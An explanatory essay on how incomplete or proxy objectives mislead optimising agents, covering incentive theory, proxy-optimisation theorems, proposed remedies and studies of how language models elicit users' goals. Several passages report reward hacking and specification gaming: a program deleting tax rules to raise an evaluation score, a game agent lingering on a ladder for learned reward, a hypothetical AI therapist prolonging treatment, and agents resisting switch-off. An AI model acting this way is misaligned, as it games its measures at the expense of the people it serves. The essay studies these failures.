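An omitted objective tends to do more harm when people delegate the choice. A tenant who forgot about noise may still hear the motorway while viewing an apartment and change their mind, but a program told to find the cheapest apartment within half an hour of work won't take the noise into account. The program can also compare ten thousand listings where the tenant would have compared ten, which makes it more likely to find the one that is cheap because of the motorway.

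Economists call the person who wants something done the principal and whoever does it the agent. The principal gives the agent a proxy objective, which stands in for everything the principal wants. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) explains that such objectives leave things out because a designer has to reduce anything to a few variables to optimise it mathematically. If a transport planner represents a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level, nothing else about the bus can affect the plan.

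Optimising hard can also turn a small mistake into a large one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote an AI agent's instructions to raise its score on an automatic evaluation. A reversed label in the test data made the agent appear wrong when it correctly pointed out missing tax clauses, so the program deleted the tax-compliance rules from the instructions. This raised the score but made the agent worse at its job. Without the program, the label would have produced only one wrong score. The objective here was wrong rather than incomplete, but an incomplete objective can mislead an optimiser in much the same way.

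### Paying for one task out of several

Employers had this problem long before AI. Supporters of paying US teachers by their students' test scores expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a model in which the opponents can be right.

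In the model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each of several tasks. The effort t costs the worker C(t) and is worth B(t) to the employer. The employer can't see the effort, only imprecise measures of some of its results, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus. With one measure and a bonus of α per unit, the best contract maximises

B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ²

where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the amount of luck in the measure. The last term is there because a bonus makes pay depend partly on luck, and the employer has to compensate the worker for that.

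When there are several tasks, a bonus for one also draws effort away from the others. If the employer can measure only task 1, the best bonus depends on

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the agent takes away from task 2 for each unit added to task 1. Suppose an extra hour of drilling is worth 10 to a school and takes half an hour from teaching students to think, which is worth 16 an hour. The net gain is 10 − 16 × ½ = 2, so the bonus should be small. If drilling takes 45 minutes from teaching students to think, the result is −2 and the school shouldn't pay a bonus at all. But if drilling makes it easier to teach students to think, the bonus should be larger than it would be for drilling alone.

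Holmstrom and Milgrom model a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care goes into it, and a job done without any care is worthless. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed price and doesn't mind how the hours are divided between speed and care. The contractor will therefore divide them as the homeowner asks if there is no bonus, but will put every hour into speed if there is even a small bonus for it. The best contract is therefore a fixed price, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

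A tiny bonus has such a drastic effect because, in the model, the contractor finds an hour of either kind of work equally burdensome. Real builders may take some pride in their work, but the model still fits several facts that simpler theories don't explain well. Piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and firms that use them often check quality carefully. In fast food, franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this difference to the fact that franchisees own the long-term value of the business and so have their own reason to look after it.

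The model also suggests that an employer can give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, with strong bonuses, and the rest to another on a fixed wage. The bonuses then don't draw effort away from the other tasks, because a different worker does them.

An employer can use these remedies only if they know what the bonus leaves out. A head teacher who knows she can't measure curiosity can decide not to pay teachers for test scores, but one who has never thought about curiosity has no reason to rule out the bonus.

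### People with narrow goals

A narrow goal can have a similar effect without a bonus. In 1990, the organisational researchers Barry Staw and Richard Boettger asked students to correct a paragraph that contained grammar and content mistakes. Students told to fix the grammar corrected less of the content than students told to do their best. Those told to do their best had to work out for themselves what a good paragraph needed, whereas the grammar instruction gave the others an incomplete answer.

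*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer, Galinsky and Bazerman, 2009) argues that managers set goals too freely and underestimate the side effects. In one of its examples, Sears set its car-repair staff a sales target of $147 an hour, and staff then overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. In another, Ford wanted the Pinto to weigh under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000, and the car turned out to have a dangerous fuel tank.

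Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists who developed goal-setting theory, replied the same year. They accused their critics of poor scholarship and of relying on anecdotes even though many experiments had shown that specific, difficult goals improve performance. They also pointed out that goal-setting researchers already knew about many of the pitfalls.

Locke and Latham are right that the Sears and Ford cases prove little, because neither company can be compared with a similar one that didn't have the targets. But an experiment that measures only the performance specified in the goal can't detect harm to anything else. If Staw and Boettger had counted only grammatical mistakes, their narrow goal would have looked like a success. The two sides were therefore partly answering different questions. Specific goals can reliably improve what they specify and still make the overall result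 worse, so researchers need to measure outcomes outside the goal to find out how often that happens.

### Ten units and three attributes

A small example shows why an incomplete objective can help at first and do harm later. A principal has ten units of a resource to divide among three attributes, a, b and c. The true value of a division is √a + √b + √c, so each extra unit of an attribute adds less than the one before. The principal tells the agent only about a and b, so the agent tries to maximise √a + √b. At the start, a and b have two units each and c has six.

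| Division (a, b, c) | What the agent maximises | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6 | 2.83 | 5.28 |
| 3, 3, 4 | 3.46 | 5.46 |
| 3⅓, 3⅓, 3⅓ | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| 4, 4, 2 | 4.00 | 5.41 |
| 4½, 4½, 1 | 4.24 | 5.24 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The agent first moves units from c, which has plenty, to a and b, which have little. The principal would have wanted this, and the true value rises until all three are equal. After that, each transfer lowers the true value, but the agent's own measure continues to rise. Taking the last unit from c adds 0.23 to that measure and removes 1.00 that the agent doesn't count. The principal ends up with 4.47, less than at the start.

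A principal who judged the agent by its early results would be pleased, because the true value doesn't fall below its starting level until c is down to about 1.1 units. By then the agent has moved more than four-fifths of the total it will move.

### When optimising a proxy is bound to end badly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of this pattern, in which a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot optimises that objective as far as it can.

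They first prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. In the example, this happens because the agent can score higher by turning c into a or b as long as any c is left.

This can be worth it for the gains elsewhere, but their main theorem gives a condition under which it is a disaster. For any level of utility, the set of states that are achievable with the available resources and at least that good must be compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, since the gains from the favoured attributes shrink while the losses from the neglected ones grow.

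If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring the person's utility down to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If the condition doesn't hold, this isn't guaranteed. The route the robot takes and the attributes the objective mentions make no difference.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only two of these into the objective. In the simulation, total utility rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two the designers choose.

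In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the theorem doesn't quite explain why proxies fail. It shows only what would happen if the floors were low enough, and often they aren't. In one of his examples, the true value is x + y, the agent maximises x alone, and neither can fall below zero. The agent always ends with a value of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who started with three of each (a value of 6) but a small gain for someone who started with two of each (a value of 4).

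The theorem also excludes any utility function with a lower limit. Neth finds this implausible, because a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. In the example with ten units, the true value can't fall below zero, yet the agent still makes the principal worse off.

Neth proposes a simpler condition. Fully optimising a proxy will do harm if some omitted attribute is currently above its floor and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the current one. In the ten-unit example, the principal starts with a division worth 5.28, and no division with c at zero is worth more than 4.47, so full optimisation must do harm. If the principal started from (0, 1, 9), worth 4.00, the same agent would make the principal better off.

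This condition is easier to apply to real decisions because we only need to check whether things are reasonably balanced now. An agent that maximises test scores could harm a school that already encourages curiosity, but may not harm one that is failing at everything. However, all these results concern where optimisation ends, not how long it takes, and a weak or slow agent may never get past the stage at which it helps.

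### Treating a means as an end

The objective can also be wrong because the search for goals stopped at a means, as with the pollution standards that were set without asking what clean air was for. A means objective on a person's own list may lead to some double counting, but an agent that optimises one can cause much worse problems.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant can't infer her reason from that choice alone. If she likes the taste, it should cook more vegetables, but if she dislikes the taste and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

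To show how much harm this kind of mistake can do, they describe an agent that moves among three states. In the first, it waits, with a small chance of leaving at each step. It then passes through an intermediate state, where the principal loses 1, and reaches the goal, where the principal gains a large amount M, before returning to the waiting state. The agent can also stay in the intermediate state for any number of steps, and the principal loses 1 at each step.

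Suppose M is 100 and the agent waits 100 steps on average. A full round then takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best the principal can hope for. Suppose the designers also give the agent a reward of 5 for each step in the intermediate state, because it leads to the goal. A full round now earns the agent 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns it 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there permanently, and the principal loses 1 at every step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, any intermediate reward above about 1, or 1% of the reward for the goal, traps the agent.

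Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. They also show how the confusion can arise unintentionally. In one common training method for AI systems, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour and choose the better one. The algorithm is designed as if they judged each clip only by the rewards in it, but people also consider what the behaviour might lead to. They may prefer a clip in which a robot picks up a key, even though the key is useful only for opening a door later.

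If people choose this way between single steps, and the algorithm has unlimited data linking all the states, it learns to reward each state for everything that state will lead to. In the three-state example, this traps the agent even if the goal is worth only slightly more than what the agent loses getting there. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of means and ends, which can still trap the agent.

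In a 2018 study, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a reward it had learned from people. Finishing the level requires using a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting the learned reward for being nearly on its way to the key. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI therapist could do the same with a patient who washes their hands obsessively. It might repeatedly get the patient to hold off for a minute, but never build up to the longer periods that would cure them and end the treatment.

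The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorems apply only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble where the goal is hard to revisit and a worthless step towards it is easy to repeat, but they haven't proved this in general. They also say their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real systems. Designers can sometimes reward progress safely, using a method Ng, Harada and Russell found in 1999 that doesn't change which behaviour scores best.

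### Protecting what the objective leaves out

One remedy for an incomplete objective is to stop the agent from changing anything the objective doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the omitted attributes stay fixed, and the objective matches the person's preferences over the remaining attributes, any improvement in the objective also makes the person better off.

If c can't change in the ten-unit example, the agent can only rearrange the four units in a and b. They are already evenly divided, so it changes nothing and the true value stays at 5.28. If it started from (1, 3, 6) instead, it would move to (2, 2, 6) and raise the true value from 5.18 to 5.28. Fixing c prevents the agent from doing harm, but also from making the useful early transfers from c. Requiring c to keep at least four units would work better, because the agent would stop at (3, 3, 4), where the true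 value is 5.46.

But a principal who has forgotten c can't ask the agent to protect it. The agent would have to avoid affecting a large, unknown set of things, and almost anything it does affects something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult.

Researchers have proposed several other responses. The table shows how each might turn out in the same example, starting from a value of 5.28.

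| Response | Final division (a, b, c) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 5, 0 | 4.47 |
| List c, but at half its proper weight | 4.44, 4.44, 1.11 | 5.27 |
| Tell the agent there is a one in four chance that c matters | 4.85, 4.85, 0.30 | 4.95 |
| Revise the objective during use | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 5.48 |
| Ask for √a + √b to equal 3.46 | between 3, 3, 0 and 3, 3, 4 | 3.46 to 5.46 |

### A fuller objective, or an uncertain one

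The obvious response is to list more of what matters. The agent would find the best division if c were listed at its proper weight. At half that weight, it would end almost exactly where it started, which is much better than where it ends when c is left out.

An agent that cares about every attribute people care about can still do badly if it trades them off differently enough from them. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that such an agent can end at a given low level of value exactly when some efficient state is that bad. A state is efficient if nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. Any division that uses all ten units is efficient, including (10, 0, 0), which is worth only 3.16. An agent that cares about all three attributes but values a 100 times as much as b or c would choose that division, and the principal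 would be worse off than if they had never mentioned c.

One example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it could serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

Testing the agent's values before use may not catch the problem. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and therefore four settings, one of which makes two trains crash. An agent could agree with people about the other three settings, rate the crash highest, and still pass a test that allows one disagreement in four. These results show that such agents are possible, but Cross and colleagues don't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

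Another response is to leave the agent unsure of what people want. If it thinks there is a one in four chance that c matters, it gives √c a quarter of the weight it gives each of the other terms and leaves c with 0.30 units instead of none. This improves the result to 4.95, though the principal is still worse off than at the start.

The main weakness of this approach is that the agent can only be uncertain about goals that it or someone else has thought of. If c isn't among those goals, the agent takes all of it. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) try to reduce this dependence by having the agent increase people's power to pursue a wide variety of goals. An agent that preserves people's options may preserve c without knowing why anyone wants it. They cautiously suggest that this could be safer than pursuing a stated utility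 directly. But a measure of power is also a proxy, and it could miss things people value for reasons other than what they can do with them.

### Revising the objective during use

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy is to let the person switch the robot off or change its objective at regular intervals. This isn't enough by itself, because a robot might destroy a great deal of an attribute its objective omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. With the worst such robot, the person's best policy is to switch it off at once.

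They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it reduces omitted attributes only to increase the ones in its objective. The person can then give it the attributes that currently matter most at the margin. At (2, 2, 6), an extra unit of a or b is worth more than an extra unit of c, so the first objective should be a and b. The person is certain to gain if the robot moves slowly enough and the person updates the objective, or stops the robot, before it goes too far. In the example, the person should stop it when the three attributes are equal.

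The person can always reach the best possible result by combining revision with protection. At each stage, the robot trades the attribute that matters most at the margin against the one that matters least, and leaves the others alone. From (2, 2, 6), it can first even out a and c to reach (4, 2, 4), worth 5.41, then a and b to reach (3, 3, 4), worth 5.46. The next step gives (3½, 3, 3½), worth 5.47, and further steps approach the maximum of 5.48.

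Neth objects that the person has to know how much every attribute matters at every stage. Someone who could measure all that would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a less demanding version where the person notices only whether things are getting better or worse overall, stops the agent when they get worse, and tries to write a better objective.

Even this can be difficult, because the harm may appear late or have some other cause, and the agent may resist being switched off. In the example, a principal who doesn't notice the decline until c is down to one unit is already slightly worse off than at the start. But revision has one advantage over the other responses, because the principal doesn't have to think of c in advance. They may discover that c matters when it disappears, much as a tenant discovers on the first night that noise matters.

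### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

In the example, mild optimisation helped and full optimisation did harm, so it might be safer to build agents that don't maximise anything. Simon described people who stop at something good enough, but a machine instructed to reach "at least" some level may still go as far as it can. SatisfIA, a research project on "aspiration-based" agents, therefore gives the agent a target to hit, so that overshooting is also a failure.

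*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends this to several measures at once. A user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than €1 each. If the request is feasible, the algorithm is certain to keep the expected totals within the range the user has set. There are usually many more ways to meet a target than to reach a maximum, so designers can have the agent choose among the ways to meet it by general safety criteria, such as changing as little as possible.

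The guarantee applies only to averages. If an agent can buy apples only in packs of three, it can average four by buying one pack two-thirds of the time and two packs the rest of the time, but it will never buy exactly four. SatisfIA gives a more alarming example. An agent asked to restore the Earth's average temperature could meet its target on average by choosing at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The SatisfIA algorithm is designed to avoid this by choosing less extreme actions at each step.

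The proof also assumes that the agent already has a correct model of the world and that the task has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one. The target level is also hard to set. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), agents whose target was too high kept exploring and never settled. In the ten-unit example, an agent with a target of 5 for √a + √b would have this problem, because the most it can reach is 4.47.

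When an objective is incomplete, the main weakness of a target for a and b is that it gives the agent no reason to look after c. To reach 3.46, the agent needs three units each of a and b, which leaves four for c. But it would still meet the target if it wasted those four units, leaving the principal with 3.46 instead of 5.46. A general rule against unnecessary changes would probably prevent that kind of waste, but it wouldn't help if the principal set the target at 4.47, which the agent can reach only by using up all of c.

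## How well language models find out what is wanted

An incomplete objective would do less harm if the agent helped the person complete it before starting work. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could do this by listing objectives that people in a given situation tend to have and asking the person which ones matter to them.

A model can fail to list the things that might matter to a user, or fail to ask which of them do. Suppose someone asks for the cheapest apartment within half an hour of work, and the model searches without considering noise. If it wouldn't mention noise even when asked what matters in an apartment, the failure is in listing. If it would mention noise but didn't check whether this tenant cares about it before searching, the failure is in asking. Researchers have mostly tested the two abilities separately.

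### Listing an organisation's objectives

In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Jay Simon and Siebert (2025) compared objectives generated by a language model with ones that decision analysts had already published. They chose six papers about organisational or policy decisions, such as how to evacuate large buildings and how to assess junior soldiers. They avoided personal decisions because people's tastes differ, so no published list could serve as the standard.

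For each decision, the two researchers gave two prompts to GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model. The first only asked for objectives. The second also explained nine properties of a good set and told the model to leave out means objectives. The researchers rated all 12 lists from 1 to 7 on each property, then had at least one author of each original paper check the ratings.

| Property | What it requires | Median score |
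|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Everyone involved can follow it | 6.25 |
| Controllable | The choice affects each objective | 5 |
| Measurable | Each objective has a clear measure | 5 |
| Operational | People can get the information they need | 5 |
| Essential | Every objective is necessary for the choice | 3 |
| Nonredundant | Nothing counts twice | 3 |
| Complete | Nothing important is missing | 2.75 |
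| Decomposable | People can judge each objective separately | 2.75 |
| Concise | Similar objectives form one group | 2 |

Most of the individual objectives were reasonable, but the lists as a whole were poor. Both lists for evacuating a building had 20 objectives, yet neither included the risk to rescuers or the effect on friends and relatives. The lists for automated driving left out speed and comfort.

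Eleven of the 12 lists contained exactly 20 objectives, so their length probably had little to do with how many objectives were relevant. The students in the listing experiments usually listed fewer than ten, but the model's longer lists still had gaps because many of their entries were means objectives. "Minimize response time", for instance, is a means objective for a self-driving car because a fast response matters mainly for safety.

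The detailed prompt instructed the model to leave such objectives out, but the model mostly failed to do so. Compared with the simple prompt, the detailed one raised only 15 of 54 scores, ten of them by half a point, and lowered six.

For two of the decisions, on cybersecurity and drug development, Simon and Siebert gave the model more help. They supplied nine of Keeney's techniques for bringing objectives to mind, such as imagining an ideal option, then criticised the model's first list and asked for a new one. With both kinds of help, each list shrank to six objectives. Concision rose from 2 to 4.5 for cybersecurity and from 2 to 5 for drug development. Completeness changed much less, rising from 3 to 4 for cybersecurity and falling from 5 to 4.5 for drug development. The extra help mainly made the lists more concise, and the criticism had to come from someone who knew decision analysis.

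The ratings have some weaknesses. The researchers knew that a model had written the lists, and they didn't rate any lists by ordinary people for comparison. The completeness scores also depend on the published lists, which may be incomplete. Each researcher had helped to write one of the six original papers. The model got its highest completeness scores on the decisions in those two papers, so the researchers don't seem to have marked it down for differing from their own work. One of the two papers, on energy use in the US Department of Defense, took its objectives from public documents that the model had probably seen in training.

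Keeney, whose paper supplied the standard for building evacuation, reviewed the model's two lists and told the researchers that "both lists are better than most individuals could create". He also said that neither was fit for a proper decision analysis, which should compare options only on fundamental objectives. The lists scored just 1.5 for completeness. The praise and the low score could both be right, because the score compares the model with an expert, while people working alone miss about half of their objectives. But Keeney's comparison with most individuals is an expert's impression, since nobody gave ordinary people the same task.

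Simon and Siebert review earlier comparisons of AI-generated goals with other goals, and the results are mixed. Experienced teachers saw no significant difference in quality between goals written by experts and goals written by ChatGPT for pupils in special education. In a 2022 study, however, people preferred randomly selected goals to ones an AI had generated for them.

GPT-4o Mini dates from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Simon and Siebert got broadly similar results from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2, though Gemini wrote shorter lists. These models are also old now, and a model from late 2026 might well produce a more complete list.

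### A model's list as a master list

In the experiments on people, a master list brought out more objectives than other prompts did, but someone had to write the list first. A language model can write a rough one in seconds for almost any decision. Means objectives and repetition do less harm in such a list than in a scoring exercise, because the person can skip them. Gaps are still a problem, because the list can't remind anyone of an objective it leaves out, such as reducing the risk to rescuers.

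Simon and Siebert recommend that people and models work together in four steps:

1. People list their objectives, and get a separate list from a model.
2. They merge the two lists, keeping only objectives that are essential and don't repeat others.
3. The model rewords the objectives to make them clearer and easier to measure. People then combine the ones that overlap.
4. People check the final set against the decision, and return to an earlier step if something is wrong.

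Like Bond and colleagues, they advise people to write their own list first, so that the model's suggestions don't bias it.

To demonstrate the procedure, Simon and Siebert made up a human list of nine objectives for the Department of Defense's energy decisions and got 12 more from a model. They merged the two lists into nine objectives, then cut those to six. Two of the merged nine had come only from the model: protecting the energy supply from attack and reducing the burden on logistics. They combined the first with another objective and dropped the second because others already covered it. The example shows how to follow the procedure but doesn't test it, because the human list was invented and nobody used the result to make a decision.

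Other decision analysts are studying how to combine people and models. Abbas, Hupman and Monger (2026), in *Assessing the Quality of Large Language Models and Human Inputs to a Decision*, propose a framework for judging what each contributes and apply it to two benchmark cases. *LAMDA* describes a method in which models turn a written account of a decision into a diagram of the choices, uncertainties and values involved. The method led to better decisions than a model alone, though people still have to review the diagram.

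For personal decisions, a model can suggest objectives but can't determine which ones the person holds. As with master lists, it is unclear whether the suggestions remind people of objectives they already had or give them new ones. If many people take their lists from the same few models, they may all adopt the same objectives.

### Answering before the request is complete

A model that can list what matters may not do so when someone simply gives it a task. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a user reveals a request gradually. They split each of 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems, into pieces. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

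In one of the problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to make 60. Eight melt each hour, leaving 12, so the answer is five hours. A model that answers before it has the melting rate will give three hours, and has to abandon that answer when it gets the rate.

In a test of 15 models, scores were 39% lower on average when a request arrived in pieces than when it arrived all at once. Scores were only about 5% lower than with the original request when all the pieces were put into one message, so the wording of the pieces was not the main problem. The models often guessed the missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it too much.

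Laban and colleagues also tried reminding two of the models of what the user had said. The table shows average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

| How the request arrived | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
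| One piece per turn, then all the pieces together | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, as in the second, the final message contained everything a model needed. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower in the last row, apparently because the earlier conversation, including its own wrong answers, affected its final answer. This resembles what Kruglanski and Webster call seizing on an answer and then freezing on it, although nothing in the experiment suggests that a model desires closure.

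*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models can do the tasks but misunderstand what users intend. It reports a method that substantially reduces the drop in scores for several models. The scores for complete requests fit this view, since the models could usually do the tasks when told what the user wanted.

These experiments are only an analogy for goal search, because the simulated user knew the whole request from the start and many of the missing pieces were facts, like the melting snowballs, rather than objectives. The 15 models also date from early 2025 or earlier.

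### Noticing a gap without asking about it

A model may fail to ask a question because it doesn't notice that anything is missing, or because it notices and answers anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to separate these explanations using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

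When Su and Cardie asked ten models whether each question was ambiguous, most recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. But when asked the questions directly, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often.

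These figures probably overstate the gap between noticing ambiguity and asking about it. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so they may partly have been agreeing with the suggestion that something was wrong. The instructions called for an answer, which may have discouraged them from asking questions. The models were also old; the newest were from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5.

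Su and Cardie think training is partly to blame. If the people who rate a model's responses prefer useful answers, the model learns to answer rather than reveal its doubts. The homeowner's bonus for speed had a similar effect on the contractor.

Newer systems also rarely ask users what they want. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. In the first part of the study, three junior researchers used an agent for two weeks and rewrote their questions when the answers disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that was missing from the first. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked limits on scope, 37% lacked precise technical terms, and 33% lacked preferences. Preferences included criteria for comparing options, so they are the closest of the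 three to objectives.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three standard tests and gave the incomplete questions to three agents. The table shows how the agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 behaved, with the range across the three tests.

| What the question left out | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 0–2% | 9–37% | 62–91% |
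| Scope | 0–2% | 5–43% | 57–93% |
| Technical terms | 0–10% | 10–43% | 48–82% |
| All of these, where present | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |

When the questions were vaguest, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification more often than the other two agents, which asked on no more than 2% of them. When only preferences were missing, even GPT-5.4 hardly ever asked about them.

The vaguest questions lowered the scores for meeting the user's original needs by 26% to 65%, but the citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before, so a user could check every citation and still miss the problem. In one case, the full question was about using a drug to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention tonsils, an agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

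Leaving out only preferences lowered the score less, and in five of nine comparisons the drop could have been due to chance. But fewer of the questions contained preferences, so the tests were more likely to miss a real drop.

The agents were sometimes reasonable not to ask, because a question about a drug and bleeding makes sense even if it doesn't mention the tonsils. Nobody in the experiment could answer their questions, so it doesn't show how much asking would have improved the reports.

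### When a question is worth asking

Answering questions takes the user's time, so a model shouldn't ask about everything. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a long line of research that treats a question as worth the time it takes if the answer is likely to improve a later decision. Researchers have recently used simulated conversations to train language models to ask questions.

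Deciding whether to ask the user a question is much like deciding whether to search for another objective. Suppose a question takes 30 seconds to answer, and a report on the wrong subject wastes 20 minutes. The question is worth asking if it has more than a 1 in 40 chance of preventing that. If a wrong answer would waste only a minute, the chance must be more than 1 in 2. Agents that work for longer should therefore ask more questions than a chatbot answering trivia, at least before they start.

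The wording of the model's questions also matters. "Is there anything else?" may not help much, just as telling students to review their lists didn't. "Do you mind traffic noise?" works like an item on a master list, but the model first has to come up with noise as a possible concern. So it could first list the objectives a tenant might have, compare the available apartments on each, and ask only about the objectives that could change its recommendation. If all the cheap apartments are quiet, it doesn't need to ask about noise.

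### What developers tell models to pursue

AI companies now publish documents about how their models should act when instructions are incomplete. OpenAI presented the latest version of its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec's five values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, supporting human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), agency means people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attention to the circumstances of those affected.

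OpenAI emphasises values because models increasingly take actions with serious consequences in situations their instructions don't cover. To use good judgment there, a model has to understand what people intend and value, as well as what they say.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new Spec about unstated goals. OpenAI wants a model that considers what the user might think on reflection and raises it with them, not one that follows instructions only literally or "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If someone wants to send an angry email, for instance, the model can point out that they may regret it, but the decision remains theirs. OpenAI says the same approach should apply to its own instructions, including the Spec, so it accepts that they may not cover everything.

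Mowshowitz considers most of the edits improvements, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Users can now override a principle about controlling side effects. This may make little practical difference, but side effects often damage things a user forgot to mention.

In January 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a new version of *Claude's constitution*. The document contrasts giving a model clear rules with developing good judgment and values that it can apply in context. Rules are more transparent in advance, but Anthropic mainly wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". A spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that models must understand the reasons for good behaviour to handle new situations.

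Broad values can cover objectives nobody thought to write down, but they leave the model to decide how much each one matters. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the October revision, OpenAI argues that greater intelligence won't settle this, because people disagree about what "helpful and safe" requires, so it also keeps explicit rules. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that models should pursue on their own.

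These documents are good evidence of what the companies intend, but weaker evidence of what their models do. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models may not follow its Model Spec. Training can lag behind the Spec, it can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also behave well in training for reasons that make it behave badly in other situations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI still says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October version.

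OpenAI has measured how well its models follow an earlier version of the Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. OpenAI considers the improvement since GPT-4o real, though part of it arose because the company had trained the older models before writing some of the rules.

OpenAI wrote these tests to cover the Spec, so they would probably miss any value the company forgot to include in it. An overall score also doesn't show how well a model finds out what a particular user wants. GPT-5.4 rarely asked about missing preferences in the research experiment, but under the Spec agents should fill in some details themselves, so it is unclear how many of those cases OpenAI would count as failures. For a more direct test, researchers could have people list their objectives in private, then give a model requests from those people that each leave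 out one objective. They could count how often the model discovered the missing objective, by asking or from context, before it acted.
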